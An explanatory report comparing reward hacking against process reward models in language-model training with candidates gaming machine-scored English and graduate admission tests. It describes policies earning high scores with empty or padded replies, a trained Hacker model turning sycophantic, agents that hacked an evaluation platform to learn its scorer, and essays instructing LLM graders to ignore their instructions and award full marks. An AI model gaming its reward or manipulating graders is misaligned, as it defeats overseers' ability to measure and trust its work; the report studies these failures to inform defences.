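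Juneja and colleagues tested the finished PRM by having it guide four GPT-OSS and Gemma models that were not used in its training. They compared it with a PRM trained on a fixed set of labels. The paper reports an average gain of 3.4 percentage points across five mathematics benchmarks, but a simple average of the scores in its table gives 2.3. It also reports that the fixed-label PRM did much worse with one of the larger models. This is based on a listed average of 72.6%, although the five scores behind that figure average 79.9%.

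The pattern of results still supports the claim that the PRM learned something general. It did slightly worse than its rival on MATH, the source of its training problems. Its gains were on the other benchmarks, the largest being about 5 points on olympiad problems.

They also trained a 12-billion-parameter policy with the PRM as its reward. This is the more relevant test for reward hacking, because the policy could learn to exploit the PRM.

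| Reward | MATH | JEEBench (Indian engineering entrance exam) | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 76.8% | 43.2% | 35.6% |
| Outcome check | 80.0% | 48.2% | 40.0% |
| PRM trained on fixed labels | 83.0% | 51.6% | 43.2% |
| PRM trained against the generator | 86.8% | 58.6% | 48.0% |

These are large improvements, and the policy clearly had not collapsed into empty replies by the time it was measured. But the paper reports only accuracy, not how the PRM's scores changed alongside it, so it is hard to tell whether hacking had begun or would have begun with longer training. The policy trained with the ordinary PRM did not collapse either, so the comparison is better evidence of a more useful reward than of protection from hacking.

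This training may also not stop the failures that other researchers saw. A filter rejects any changed step that is less than half or more than twice as long as the original, or whose meaning is too different from it. This keeps the errors plausible, but it also rules out "Thank you.", an empty opening sentence or a whole solution written as one step. A PRM trained this way could therefore become very good at finding bad mathematics and still give full marks to a reply with no mathematics in it.

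The PRM also missed some mathematical errors, particularly theorems used where they don't apply. For instance, it accepted a test for alternating series on a series whose signs don't alternate with every term. Juneja and colleagues think the PRM had little chance to learn such errors because the generator rarely produced them. A stronger generator might help, since in their experiments enlarging the generator improved results more than enlarging the PRM did.

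*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (June 2026) argues that developers should judge a PRM by its effect on the policy that learns from it. Its method adds difficult wrong steps to the training data without new human labels and introduces harder cases gradually. It aims to reduce known weaknesses in PRMs, not to produce a perfect one.

Removing one weakness can lead a policy to exploit another. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares PRMs trained with and without step labels. Policies eventually hacked both, but considerably later with the PRM trained without them. In a further run, empty and meaningless replies disappeared, but the policy learned to write its full solution as one long step.

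### Updating the PRM while the policy trains

If a PRM is trained before the policy, its training data contains only the kinds of text that existed at the time. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* attributes the reward hacking in its agent experiment to the policy drifting too far from the attempts the PRM was trained on, and to there being too few of those attempts.

The project's main method therefore works in rounds. The current policy makes many attempts at its tasks, the developers train a PRM on those attempts, and the policy trains against that PRM. The developers then train the next PRM on fresh attempts from the new policy. This is similar to Pearson's cycle of releases, except that the PRM learns from everything the new policy tends to write, not just from a list of known tricks. DeepSeek similarly alternated between improving its proof verifier and its proof writer.

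Updates can also be continuous. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a method called PRIME, which updates a PRM during the policy's training using only whether each final answer is right. It can do this because it uses an "implicit" PRM. As *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) explains, this kind of PRM compares two versions of a language model. One is a fixed reference, and the other trains on attempts labelled right or wrong. The reward for a piece of text is

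reward = β × log(probability in the trained version / probability in the reference version)

where β is a constant that sets the scale. If the trained version gives a token a probability of 0.6, the reference gives it 0.3 and β is 0.1, the token's reward is 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07. Training adjusts the token rewards so that their total predicts whether the whole answer is right. No one needs to label individual steps, so each new batch of attempts can update the PRM.

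If a policy starts to earn high scores with an empty reply, the outcome check will label that reply wrong, and the next update should lower its score. But *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* points out that the PRM learns from labels on whole answers yet has to score unfinished ones. Many different sets of token rewards add up to the same total, so the total can be accurate even if the credit for particular steps is not. The outcome check also labels faulty reasoning right when it happens to reach the right answer, so the update reinforces it. The method needs known answers, so it can't replace human or model judgement on problems without them.

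Developers could also update a detector instead of the reward model. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model, the Hacker, to search for weaknesses in a fixed reward model, and another, the Auditor, to recognise the resulting responses from the reward model's internal activity. Their reward models learned from people's preferences between whole answers, so they were not PRMs. The Hacker is a policy that optimises for high scores, so it could presumably find an empty reply that Juneja and colleagues' generator would have to discard.

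An Auditor trained on one kind of task also helped to suppress hacking on others, which is encouraging evidence that a detector can learn more than a list of known tricks. But hacking also spread between tasks. A Hacker trained to game coding tasks became more sycophantic (more inclined to flatter or agree with users) without being rewarded for it.

### How quickly a list of tricks goes out of date

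Pearson's detectors lost their effect over months, because candidates first had to find out that a template no longer worked, and then someone had to write a new one, publish it and persuade others to memorise it. Until then, the old list of templates still caught people.

A policy needs none of these steps. The one that Tiwari and colleagues trained with the Qwen PRM settled on its single empty sentence within 100 updates. If the developer then adds a detector that gives that sentence a reward of zero, but a slightly different sentence still earns 0.9, training will favour the new sentence as soon as the policy happens to write it. The policy is now training against both the PRM and the detector, and if they stay fixed, it can find a weakness in the combination. A list of known failures still helps a developer spot them early, and the developer can also search the policy's output for repeated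 text, as Pearson does with exam responses. But the list is weak protection if the policy can keep training after the list stops changing.

The evidence for continual updating is reasonable but incomplete. Pearson's flagged share recovered after every release, which is good evidence that an old detector needs replacing. The agent experiment shows a fixed PRM becoming misleading as the policy changed. Juneja and colleagues show that training against an opponent can make a PRM more useful to models not involved in its training, but their PRM stayed fixed while the policy trained. A direct test would train the same policy against a fixed PRM and an updated one, and compare how far reward and accuracy diverged.

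The resources needed depend on where the labels come from. Pearson has to pay for monitoring, human judgements and repeated validation for as long as the test runs. Juneja and colleagues' method took 72 hours of GPU time, only a fifth more than the rival PRM's 60, but it also needs worked solutions to create and check the errors. Training in rounds requires new attempts and a new PRM each round, and an agent's attempts can be slow to collect. This was part of DeepSeek's reason for avoiding PRMs in R1.

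A simpler alternative is to stop using the PRM before the policy learns to exploit it. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent trained on both process and outcome rewards. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell, because the agent kept gathering evidence and often never committed to a final result. The researchers repeated the training but reduced the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. This avoided the decline without any change to the reward model. However, the agent's average score on three types of task was 0.568, hardly better than the 0.559 it reached with outcome rewards alone.

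## When does a second marker help?

Besides detecting tricks and retraining scorers, testing agencies limit how much a machine's score can count, usually by having a person mark the same response. This helps more when the two markers make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly accepts 10% of bad answers, and an answer passes only if both accept it. Then 1% of bad answers pass if the markers' mistakes are unrelated, but 10% still pass if the same answers fool both.

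People and automated essay scorers tend to make different mistakes. Zhang (2013), in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*, notes that human raters can change their standards over time, or let one strong feature of an essay influence the whole mark. A machine applies the same rule to every essay but can't follow an argument. One trick essay in ETS's e-rater study repeated several paragraphs 37 times. E-rater gave it the highest possible score, while the human readers gave it the lowest. An agency that compares the two scores will notice a gap like this, but how much the writer gains depends on the agency's rules for resolving it.

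### How much the machine's score counts

In a check-score design, the machine's score never enters the final mark. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE Issue and Argument* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) describes how this worked on the GRE. One person and e-rater both scored the essay, and the human score stood if the two were close. Otherwise, a second person scored the essay and ETS averaged the two human scores. If those differed by more than a point, a third person scored it. According to PowerScore, a test-preparation company, the limit for the gap between the first human score and e-rater's was half a point in 2015.

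In a contributory design, the final mark is a weighted average of the human and machine scores. The weights can be equal, or one marker can count twice as much as the other. Here too, agencies normally call in another person when the scores differ by more than a set limit. In a machine-only design, people read at most a sample of the responses.

The table shows what happens to a padded essay that a person marks 2 and the machine marks 5, if any further reader also marks it 2.

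| Design | Calculation | Final mark |
|---|---|---|
| Check score | (2 + 2)/2, from two people | 2 |
| Contributory, equal weights, no limit | (2 + 5)/2 | 3.5 |
| Contributory, machine counts double, no limit | (2 + 5 + 5)/3 | 4 |
| Contributory, second person called in, all three scores averaged | (2 + 5 + 2)/3 | 3 |
| Machine only | 5 | 5 |
| Machine only, but people re-mark a random 5% | 2 if the essay is in the sample, otherwise 5 | 4.85 on average |

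ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) describes a testing programme that averaged all three scores whenever the human and machine scores differed by more than a point, because its analysis had found that this gave the most accurate and reliable marks. Averaging makes sense for ordinary essays, where any of the three scores might be wrong. But when an essay is padded, the machine's score is the wrong one, and the average keeps a third of its error.

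Milder padding can keep the scores within the limit. If a person gives an essay 3 and the machine gives it 4, the scores are within a one-point limit, so no one else marks the essay. It gets 3 under the check-score design and 3.5 under a contributory design with equal weights.

ETS nevertheless recommends contributory scoring when the evidence for the machine's scores is good, because combining human and machine scores tends to be more reliable than using the machine only as a check. It suggests check scores when the evidence is less clear, and human scores alone when it is weak. In *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) compared six ways of calculating the score on six samples of essays and argued that the GRE should switch to contributory scoring. The check-score design therefore protects better against gamed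 essays but is somewhat less reliable on honest ones.

### Which tests use which design today?

It is unclear which design the GRE now uses. An ETS web page from March 2020 described averaging the human and machine scores when they closely agree. According to ETS's *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025), each essay receives an e-rater score, but the guide doesn't explain how that score affects the final mark. The design matters more now because candidates have written one essay instead of two since September 2023, and a second essay can no longer offset a scoring mistake on the first. ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores* adds that trained analysts check all essays with software that looks for similar texts, which should help against memorised passages whatever the scoring design.

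The TOEFL, ETS's test of English for university applicants, used contributory scoring in 2013 but now relies much more on the machine. Since January 2026, ETS's own AI engine has scored the speaking and writing sections, with human ratings used for training and oversight, according to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2026). TOEFL Resources, a blog about the test, quotes an ETS document as saying that AI does most of the scoring and people review a sample. Sabancı University's *2026 TOEFL iBT*, a notice about the changes, says that both human raters and AI evaluate the responses. ETS's account is probably more reliable than Sabancı's, but it doesn't give the size of the sample or explain what happens when a reviewer disagrees with the engine.

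Speed was one reason for the new design. The *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists automated scoring and delivery of results within 72 hours among the design's requirements, and people would have trouble reading every response in that time.

TOEFL candidates can pay to have scoring specialists review their speaking or writing, according to ETS's *TOEFL iBT Information Bulletin*. They have 30 days to ask, and the new score counts even if it is lower. This protects people whose marks are too low but does little about gaming, since a candidate whose padded answer scored too high has no reason to ask for a review.

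### Pearson adds people to its detector

Pearson, by contrast, added human raters in 2024 for two speaking tasks on PTE Academic, in which candidates describe an image or retell a lecture. Its 2022 detector could give a templated response zero without human review, but only when the evidence was strong, so many doubtful cases kept their marks. Hughes and Clesham explain that the raters score the content of each response while seeing one of three labels from the detector: significant evidence of gaming, some evidence, or little to none. If the rater's content score differs at all from the machine's, a senior rater decides.

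Raters can't keep up with all the templates in circulation, so the labels give them information they would otherwise lack. But the labels also make the two markers less independent. A rater who sees "significant evidence of gaming" may give a lower mark than they would have given based on the response alone. If the detector was wrong, the rater may repeat its mistake, and no senior rater will see the response because the scores agree. Pearson also plans to train the detector on the raters' judgements. Some of those judgements will reflect the detector's labels, so the detector could become more confident in its errors. Having some raters mark without the labels would show how often the labels change raters' marks.

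Pearson tested the new layer on 998 people who took a trial version of the test. Their speaking scores with and without the human marks had a correlation of 0.95, so adding human raters left most candidates in nearly the same order. This is partly because the raters affect only the content marks on two tasks, so the two calculations have much in common.

The correlation doesn't show whether the new scores are better. It would be about 0.95 if every candidate's score moved up or down at random by about a third of a standard deviation, or if 30 of the 998 candidates lost two standard deviations each and everyone else's score stayed the same. In the first case, the human layer would mostly have added noise, while in the second it could have caught 30 people using templates. To distinguish between these cases, Pearson would need to report whose scores changed and whether independent experts agreed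 with the changes.

The trial also didn't test the most distinctive part of the design, because the raters couldn't see the detector's labels. Its participants may have had less reason to game the test than candidates who need a visa. ETS warns against generalising from unmotivated field-test participants to real candidates.

### What ETS requires before a machine scores alone

In 2013 Zhang considered automated essay scoring too immature to be the only marker in a high-stakes test. Zhang set three conditions for using it alone: outsiders must be able to understand how the system produces its scores, broad evidence must show that the scores are valid, and the testing agency must be able to catch faulty scores before reporting them.

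ETS later added more specific requirements for agencies that use only machine scores. They should have a tested method of detecting unusual responses, because the ordinary scoring model may not recognise them, and have people rate a sample of responses on a fixed schedule. The risk that users mistake the scores for human ones should also be low.

Its main measure of accuracy compares the machine with an essay's "true score", the average mark it would get from a very large number of trained raters:

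PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared difference between machine scores and true scores) / (variance of true scores)

PRMSE stands for proportional reduction in mean squared error. If true scores have a standard deviation of one point, a PRMSE of 0.95 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.22 points, and 0.70 to about 0.55 points. ETS considers machine and human scores largely interchangeable when PRMSE is above 0.95, and sees very little support for using the machine when it is below 0.70. Between these values, the standard should be higher if the test has serious consequences or if the machine's score makes up much of the result.

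The lower limit comes partly from the standard that agencies often apply to human raters, but ETS points out that a machine's errors may be related to other facts about the candidate, whereas human errors usually aren't. Averaging several essays reduces random errors, but it doesn't help if the machine overrates every long essay. ETS therefore also compares average human and machine scores for each group of candidates, commonly with a limit of 0.10 or 0.15 standard deviations. The 0.68 gap for GRE issue essays from mainland China was far above either limit.

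Language models need further checks. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024), in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, recommend documenting why the agency chose the model and its prompt, having experts review responses at every score level, and testing for bias. The agency should also score the same responses repeatedly over time. In the researchers' own test, with two models set to give the least random output possible, a version of Llama always repeated its scores but GPT-4 did not. They also warn about answers that tell the model to ignore its instructions and give full marks, which worked on some of the models they tried.

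They then had GPT-4 score essays from three ETS tests, using each test's rubric but no marked examples. On the GRE, its agreement with human raters was 0.76, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.88 for e-rater. It also did worse than e-rater on the TOEFL and on Praxis, a test for future teachers. They concluded that the evidence was too weak to justify using GPT-4 as the only marker in these tests. Their conclusion doesn't apply to the TOEFL's current engine, which ETS trained on human ratings. GPT-4 is also now several generations old.

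### An outcome check beside the step score

A developer training a policy can rarely have people mark every attempt, so the second marker has to be another program. The most common choice is an outcome check, which helps because it makes different mistakes from a PRM. It rejects the empty replies that some PRMs accept, while a PRM can catch faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Training results support using both. A few known answers kept Cheng and colleagues' training from collapsing, and Ding, Lv and colleagues' combined reward did better than the outcome check alone.

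As with essays, the rule for combining the scores matters. Suppose that on a problem the policy can't solve, the PRM gives an honest attempt with a mistake 0.2 and an empty reply 1, while the outcome check gives both 0. Averaging the two scores gives the honest attempt 0.1 and the empty reply 0.5, so training still favours writing nothing. Multiplying them gives both replies 0, which removes the incentive to write nothing but also removes the PRM's guidance on hard problems. On a problem the policy can solve, a right answer with a PRM score of 0.9 averages 0.95, which is higher than the empty reply's 0.5. This may be part of why adding the two rewards worked on MATH, where Ding, Lv and colleagues' larger policy could already solve more than half of the problems.

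Pairing a PRM with an outcome check helps less when the PRM's labels come from final answers, as in *Math-Shepherd*. If the model that continues the solutions often recovers from a particular kind of wrong step, the PRM learns to score that step highly, and the outcome check then passes the solution. A PRM trained on human judgements of each step is more likely to mark the step as wrong. Cheng and colleagues' PRM was trained this way, but one of their runs still collapsed after the outcome check accepted some endlessly repetitive solutions.

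### Several models as markers

Developers can also combine several learned scorers, and Casabianca and colleagues' essays show when this improves accuracy. The table gives the correlation between each score and the marks of a second human reader.

| Test | First human reader | E-rater | GPT-4 | Average of e-rater and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE (275 essays) | .90 | .83 | .85 | .87 |
| Praxis (269 essays) | .94 | .80 | .53 | .75 |
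| TOEFL (123 essays) | .70 | .68 | .79 | .84 |

On the GRE and TOEFL, the average of e-rater's and GPT-4's scores was better than either machine's scores alone, which suggests that some of their errors cancelled out. The TOEFL sample was small, however. On Praxis, GPT-4 was so much less accurate that the average was worse than e-rater alone. A second marker therefore has to be reasonably accurate as well as different from the first. Casabianca and colleagues add that close agreement with people doesn't show that the machines had good reasons for their scores.

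These correlations come from ordinary essays, but training pushes a policy toward text that every marker overrates. In this invented example, two PRMs with different weaknesses score four solutions.

| Solution | PRM A | PRM B | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Empty sentence | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Long and wrong | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Wrong in a way that neither PRM detects | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

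Taking the lower score protects better against the second and third solutions, because a mistaken high score from one PRM can't outweigh a low score from the other. Neither rule helps with the fourth. If the policy ever writes it, training will favour it over the correct solution. Tiwari and colleagues' Qwen and Skywork PRMs look like a good pair, since one gave high scores to an empty sentence and the other to elaborate, flawed solutions. But it isn't clear whether each would have given a low score to the text that the other overrated.

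Two PRMs trained on the same labels are more likely to share a weakness like the one in the fourth row. If the labels mark a certain kind of wrong step as correct, both models learn to approve it. If correct steps in the training data tend to use confident, formal wording, both can learn to treat that wording as a sign of correctness. And if the data contains no empty replies, neither model has learned how to score one. Training the same model twice with different random starting values changes some of its errors, but both runs still learn from the same labels.

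Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that combining several reward models that score whole answers reduced reward hacking. It helped more when the models differed in their initial training on general text than when they differed only in their later training on human preferences. But no combination stopped the hacking completely, because all the models shared some errors. For example, policies trained to be helpful learned to write their answers as lists, which every model in the group overrated. PRMs from different companies, trained on labels from different sources, would probably be a safer combination, although companies often use the same public data.

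Repeated judgments from one model are even less independent. Zhao and colleagues took a majority vote over five attempts, but this didn't reliably stop their judges from accepting empty answers.

### Checking the verifier's criticisms

DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek published in November 2025, has a second marker that checks the first one's reasons. The first marker, called the verifier, reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. DeepSeek first rewarded the verifier for matching human experts' scores, but it could correctly give a bad proof 0 while inventing the faults it listed. A proof writer trained on such criticism would learn to fix problems that didn't exist.

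DeepSeek therefore trained a "meta-verifier" on expert ratings of the verifier's criticisms, to judge whether the faults are real and whether they justify the score. DeepSeek multiplied the verifier's reward by this judgement, so a correct score with invented reasons earned little. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. However, these quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to score well on it. Some of the gain could therefore come from criticisms that merely looked convincing, and ratings by new human experts would be stronger evidence.

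A meta-verifier can reject an invented fault, but it has nothing to check when the verifier misses a real one. To reduce this risk, DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on each new proof and accepted the proof only if no run found a fault that the meta-verifier confirmed. This works if different runs find different faults, but every run is likely to miss the same fault if the model can't do the mathematics needed to find it. DeepSeek also trained the final verifier to do the meta-verifier's job, so the two markers were the same model with different instructions.

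The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, and solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. These results reflect the whole system, including a great deal of computation on each problem, so they don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

### Proofs that a computer can check

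Formal proof checking gives the most independent second marker. The policy writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. The checker didn't learn from labels, so it doesn't reward length, confident wording or familiar phrases, and it rejects an empty reply because there is no proof to check.

Policies can learn from this kind of marking. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024) describes how AlphaProof trained by searching for proofs in Lean and learning from those that passed. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's olympiad. In November 2026, formal checking settled a far harder case. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge,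 a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for a person to read closely. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also confirmed it by computer (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

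A proof checker can confirm only that the proof establishes the statement it was given. If someone mistranslates a problem into Lean, a policy can earn full marks by proving something easier. This is one reason people translated the olympiad problems for AlphaProof by hand. Someone still has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original question, but the statement and definitions are usually much shorter than the proof.

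Lean also doesn't check whether a valid step is useful. A policy rewarded for each valid line could write many true but irrelevant results, much as other policies split easy work into many steps. Rewarding only a finished proof avoids this but gives no credit for a promising attempt that fails. A PRM could help guide the search while Lean determines whether the proof is accepted, just as e-rater could prompt a second reading on the GRE without setting the mark.

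## Where does the comparison between test-takers and trained models fail?

Candidates and policies can both learn to write what a scorer overrates. But a candidate takes a test a handful of times and relies on other people for advice, while a policy gets a score on every attempt and training adjusts it after every batch. These differences affect how quickly a trick spreads and what a penalty can do to counter it.

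### How a trick spreads

Pearson's *PTE Retake Policy* (2024) lets candidates take its English tests up to 12 times in 12 months, but they must receive their scores from one sitting before booking the next. In *Drawing on repeat test takers to study test preparation practices* (2020), Knoch, Huisman and colleagues interviewed 60 people who had taken PTE Academic more than once and found that they changed their preparation based on their previous scores. Most of the significant improvements were in speaking, where candidates used various strategies, some of them unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure.

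Zou, Zheng and Wang (2025) report in *A Case Study of Washback and Test Preparation* that many of the candidates in these interviews worked on their fluency, often because high-scoring friends or coaches had suggested that faster speech could raise their scores. Many also practised by talking to voice-recognition systems such as Google's, to get an idea of how machine scoring works. These systems respond at once but are only a rough substitute for Pearson's scorer, whereas a policy trains on its real scorer.

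Suppose a policy writes 10,000 attempts in each round of training, and in the first round one of them uses a trick that never produces a right answer. The PRM gives attempts with the trick a score of 1. It gives ordinary attempts 0.5, and 40% of those are right. Each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of attempt by a factor proportional to its score, so the ratio of trick attempts to ordinary ones doubles every round.

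| Rounds of training | Attempts using the trick, out of 10,000 | Average PRM score | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 40% |
| 5 | 32 | 0.50 | 40% |
| 10 | 929 | 0.55 | 36% |
| 15 | 7,662 | 0.88 | 9% |
| 20 | 9,906 | 1.00 | 0.4% |

A developer who watched only the averages would notice almost nothing for the first five rounds, but the trick would have become dominant by round 15.

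Real training is less regular. The trick may never appear in the model's attempts, and the size of each change depends on the algorithm. GRPO can change the model a lot in a single update because it magnifies score differences within a group of attempts. If one attempt in a group of eight scores 1 and the others score 0.5, the higher score is about 2.6 standard deviations above the group's average.

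A candidate with the same 1-in-10,000 chance of finding a trick by accident at each sitting would have about a 0.12% chance of finding it in 12 sittings. A candidate who did find it would see only a higher score for speaking or writing, without knowing which answer had raised it. Other candidates would benefit only if someone worked out the trick and told them.

### Gaming without intent

Hughes and Clesham prefer the word "gaming" to "cheating" because candidates' intentions vary so much. Coaches have told some candidates to repeat only part of a sentence they hear, on the theory that more words mean more chances to make a mistake. Others have learned to fill every second of the response time with irrelevant material, or to imitate a British accent. These candidates are following bad advice about how the scorer works, not trying to cheat.

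Bad advice can persist because candidates and teachers rarely check whether it works. *Washback in language assessment* (Green, 2013), a review of research on how tests affect teaching, describes teachers who copy a test's format in class without solid evidence that this raises scores. Green's own study of IELTS, an English test, found no substantial benefit from focusing on the test instead of taking a broader course in academic English. Preparation does help modestly on average. *The impact of test preparation on performance of large-scale educational tests*, which combines the results of 28 studies, estimates the gain at about a quarter of a standard deviation.

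Training filters out useless tricks more strictly than coaching does. A habit that doesn't raise the score is reinforced only by chance, so the tricks that last are mostly ones that work. A model can also learn these tricks without planning to. Tiwari and colleagues emphasise that ordinary reinforcement learning found the weaknesses in their PRMs "without adversarial intent". The policy that ended up writing a single empty sentence needed no information about the PRM, because the algorithm made that sentence more likely each time it scored well. But some AI agents seem to seek out information about scoring. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation were mainly trying to learn how its scorer worked.

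### Why penalties deter people but not policies

A candidate tempted to use a template can weigh the possible gain against the risk of losing a university place or a visa. Pearson warns candidates that opening a second account to get round its limit on sittings may break its malpractice rules. Such a warning can deter people who have never broken the rule.

A penalty in training has a direct effect only on text that the policy actually writes, and it is just another number in the reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* gives an example. For most wrong answers, the reward is

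reward = max(0, process score − 0.3 if the solution goes round in circles − 0.5 if it lacks a marked final answer)

Suppose a solution with a marked answer repeats its early steps and gets a process score of 0.8. After the penalty it still receives 0.5, more than an honest attempt that scores 0.4. A solution with a process score of 0.4 and no marked answer already receives 0, so repetition doesn't lower its reward. A correct answer receives the full reward of 1 with no penalty for repetition, which pushes the policy toward solving the problem more strongly than the penalties do.

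A detector that catches most cases of a trick may deter people but still not stop a model from learning it. In one test, Pearson's detector caught 58% of heavily templated essays. A person facing a 58% chance of losing a visa might well decide against the trick. But suppose a model is being trained with a detector that has the same catch rate, and a trick scores 0 when caught and 1 otherwise. The trick would average 0.42. If honest attempts average 0.3, training still favours the trick, especially the versions that escape the detector.

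Developers can sometimes do better by making a trick impossible to reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a hard constraint can remove a trick more directly than a penalty. The format rules in *ScalePRM* worked this way, but such rules cover only the tricks their designers anticipated.

### Who pays for a false alarm?

A false accusation can seriously harm an honest candidate, so agencies accept that they will miss some gaming. Samant and colleagues write that before Pearson puts a new detector into use, people also check a sample of the recent responses it flags to make sure it doesn't penalise anyone unfairly.

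The right cut-off depends on the relative cost of the two mistakes. Suppose that a response has a probability p of being gamed, that penalising an honest response costs F, and that missing a gamed one costs M. Flagging the response has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and letting it through has an expected cost of pM. Flagging is therefore the better choice when

p > F / (F + M)

An agency that considers a false accusation 19 times as bad as a missed case should flag only responses that are at least 95% likely to be gamed. A developer who considers the two mistakes equally bad can set the cut-off at 50%, and one who considers a missed case worse can reasonably set it lower. For example, the 20% cut-off that Lightman and colleagues used when labelling steps as wrong makes sense if accepting a wrong step is four times as bad as rejecting a right one.

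A policy has no right of appeal, but strict scoring can still do damage because it discourages sound reasoning that looks unusual. Suppose 2% of a policy's attempts use an unorthodox method that works, and the PRM gives them 0.25 while other attempts get 0.5. Under the rule from the earlier example, the method's odds halve each round. After ten rounds, the policy uses it about once in 50,000 attempts.

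A student who gets a low mark for an original argument still knows the argument and can use it elsewhere. A policy penalized for such an argument may stop producing it altogether, and the developer then has little chance of noticing the PRM's mistake. Developers should therefore not assume that false alarms are harmless just because no one complains about them.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

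Some differences favour the developer. An agency can't control how much candidates change between sittings, but a developer can limit how far a policy moves from its starting point. The usual method, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains, is to train the policy to maximise

average reward − β × KL

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the policy's responses differ from those of a reference model, usually the policy before training. It is the average, over the policy's responses, of log(probability under the policy / probability under the reference model). The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

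*GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, gives the formula for where such training ends up if it runs to completion. Each response's final probability is proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward / β)

The next table applies this to the trick that starts at 1 in 10,000 and scores 1 when everything else scores 0.5.

| β | Final share of attempts using the trick |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12% |
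| 0.1 | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 69% |
| 0.025 | Over 99.99% |

A strong enough penalty keeps the trick rare, but halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 lets it make up most of the model's outputs. The penalty also restricts real improvements just as much, since a good method that starts out as rare as the trick and scores as well ends up with the same share of outputs.

### How far is too far?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements of this limit. They worked with GPT-3 models and with reward models that score whole answers, not steps. A large reward model stood in for human judges, which let them measure the "true" score of any response. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then used those to select or train responses. As the policy moved away from its starting point, its true score first rose and then fell. For best-of-N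 selection, the curve was

true score = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the reward model. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the true score peaks at 1 when d is 2, and returns to its starting value of 0 when d is 4. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula, with the logarithm of d in the brackets. The researchers fitted the best-of-N formula to results for up to 1,000 candidates per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

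Policies trained with and without the KL penalty had about the same true score at any given distance from the starting policy, so the penalty's effect was much like stopping training early. Gao, Schulman and Hilton caution that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

More training data for the reward model allows a policy to move further, but not by much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive the best achievable improvement in true score as roughly proportional to

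√(the smaller of K and log M)

where K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of human or model comparisons used to train the reward model. Moving further than about log M brings no more benefit and risks hacking. Increasing M from 10,000 to 100,000 raises log M from 9.2 to 11.5, so ten times as much labelling allows the policy to move only 25% further and improves the best result by about 12%. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models of three sizes. They did not test PRMs. If the same relationship holds for them, collecting more step labels is a slow way to make longer training safe.

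How a developer applies the limit also matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy worked better than using a weaker penalty from the start or weakening the penalty gradually. The paper's explanation is that each reset keeps the policy close to a region where the reward model has already proved reliable.

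*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that stopping training when a detector found signs of hacking gave better results than a KL penalty. GPT-4 judged the responses in that comparison, so the result depends partly on how well it judges.

### Stopping in time

The best evidence on limiting a PRM's influence comes from the video-editing agents in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, where phasing out the process reward prevented a decline. The table shows results on 81 editing tasks not used in training.

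| Reward | Average score | Attempts cut off before finishing | Turns containing self-correction phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.284 | 1.5% | 17.7% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.3% | 19.0% |
| Outcome and PRM, constant weight | 0.334 | 44.1% | 24.8% |
| Outcome and PRM, weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 6.2% | 36.0% |

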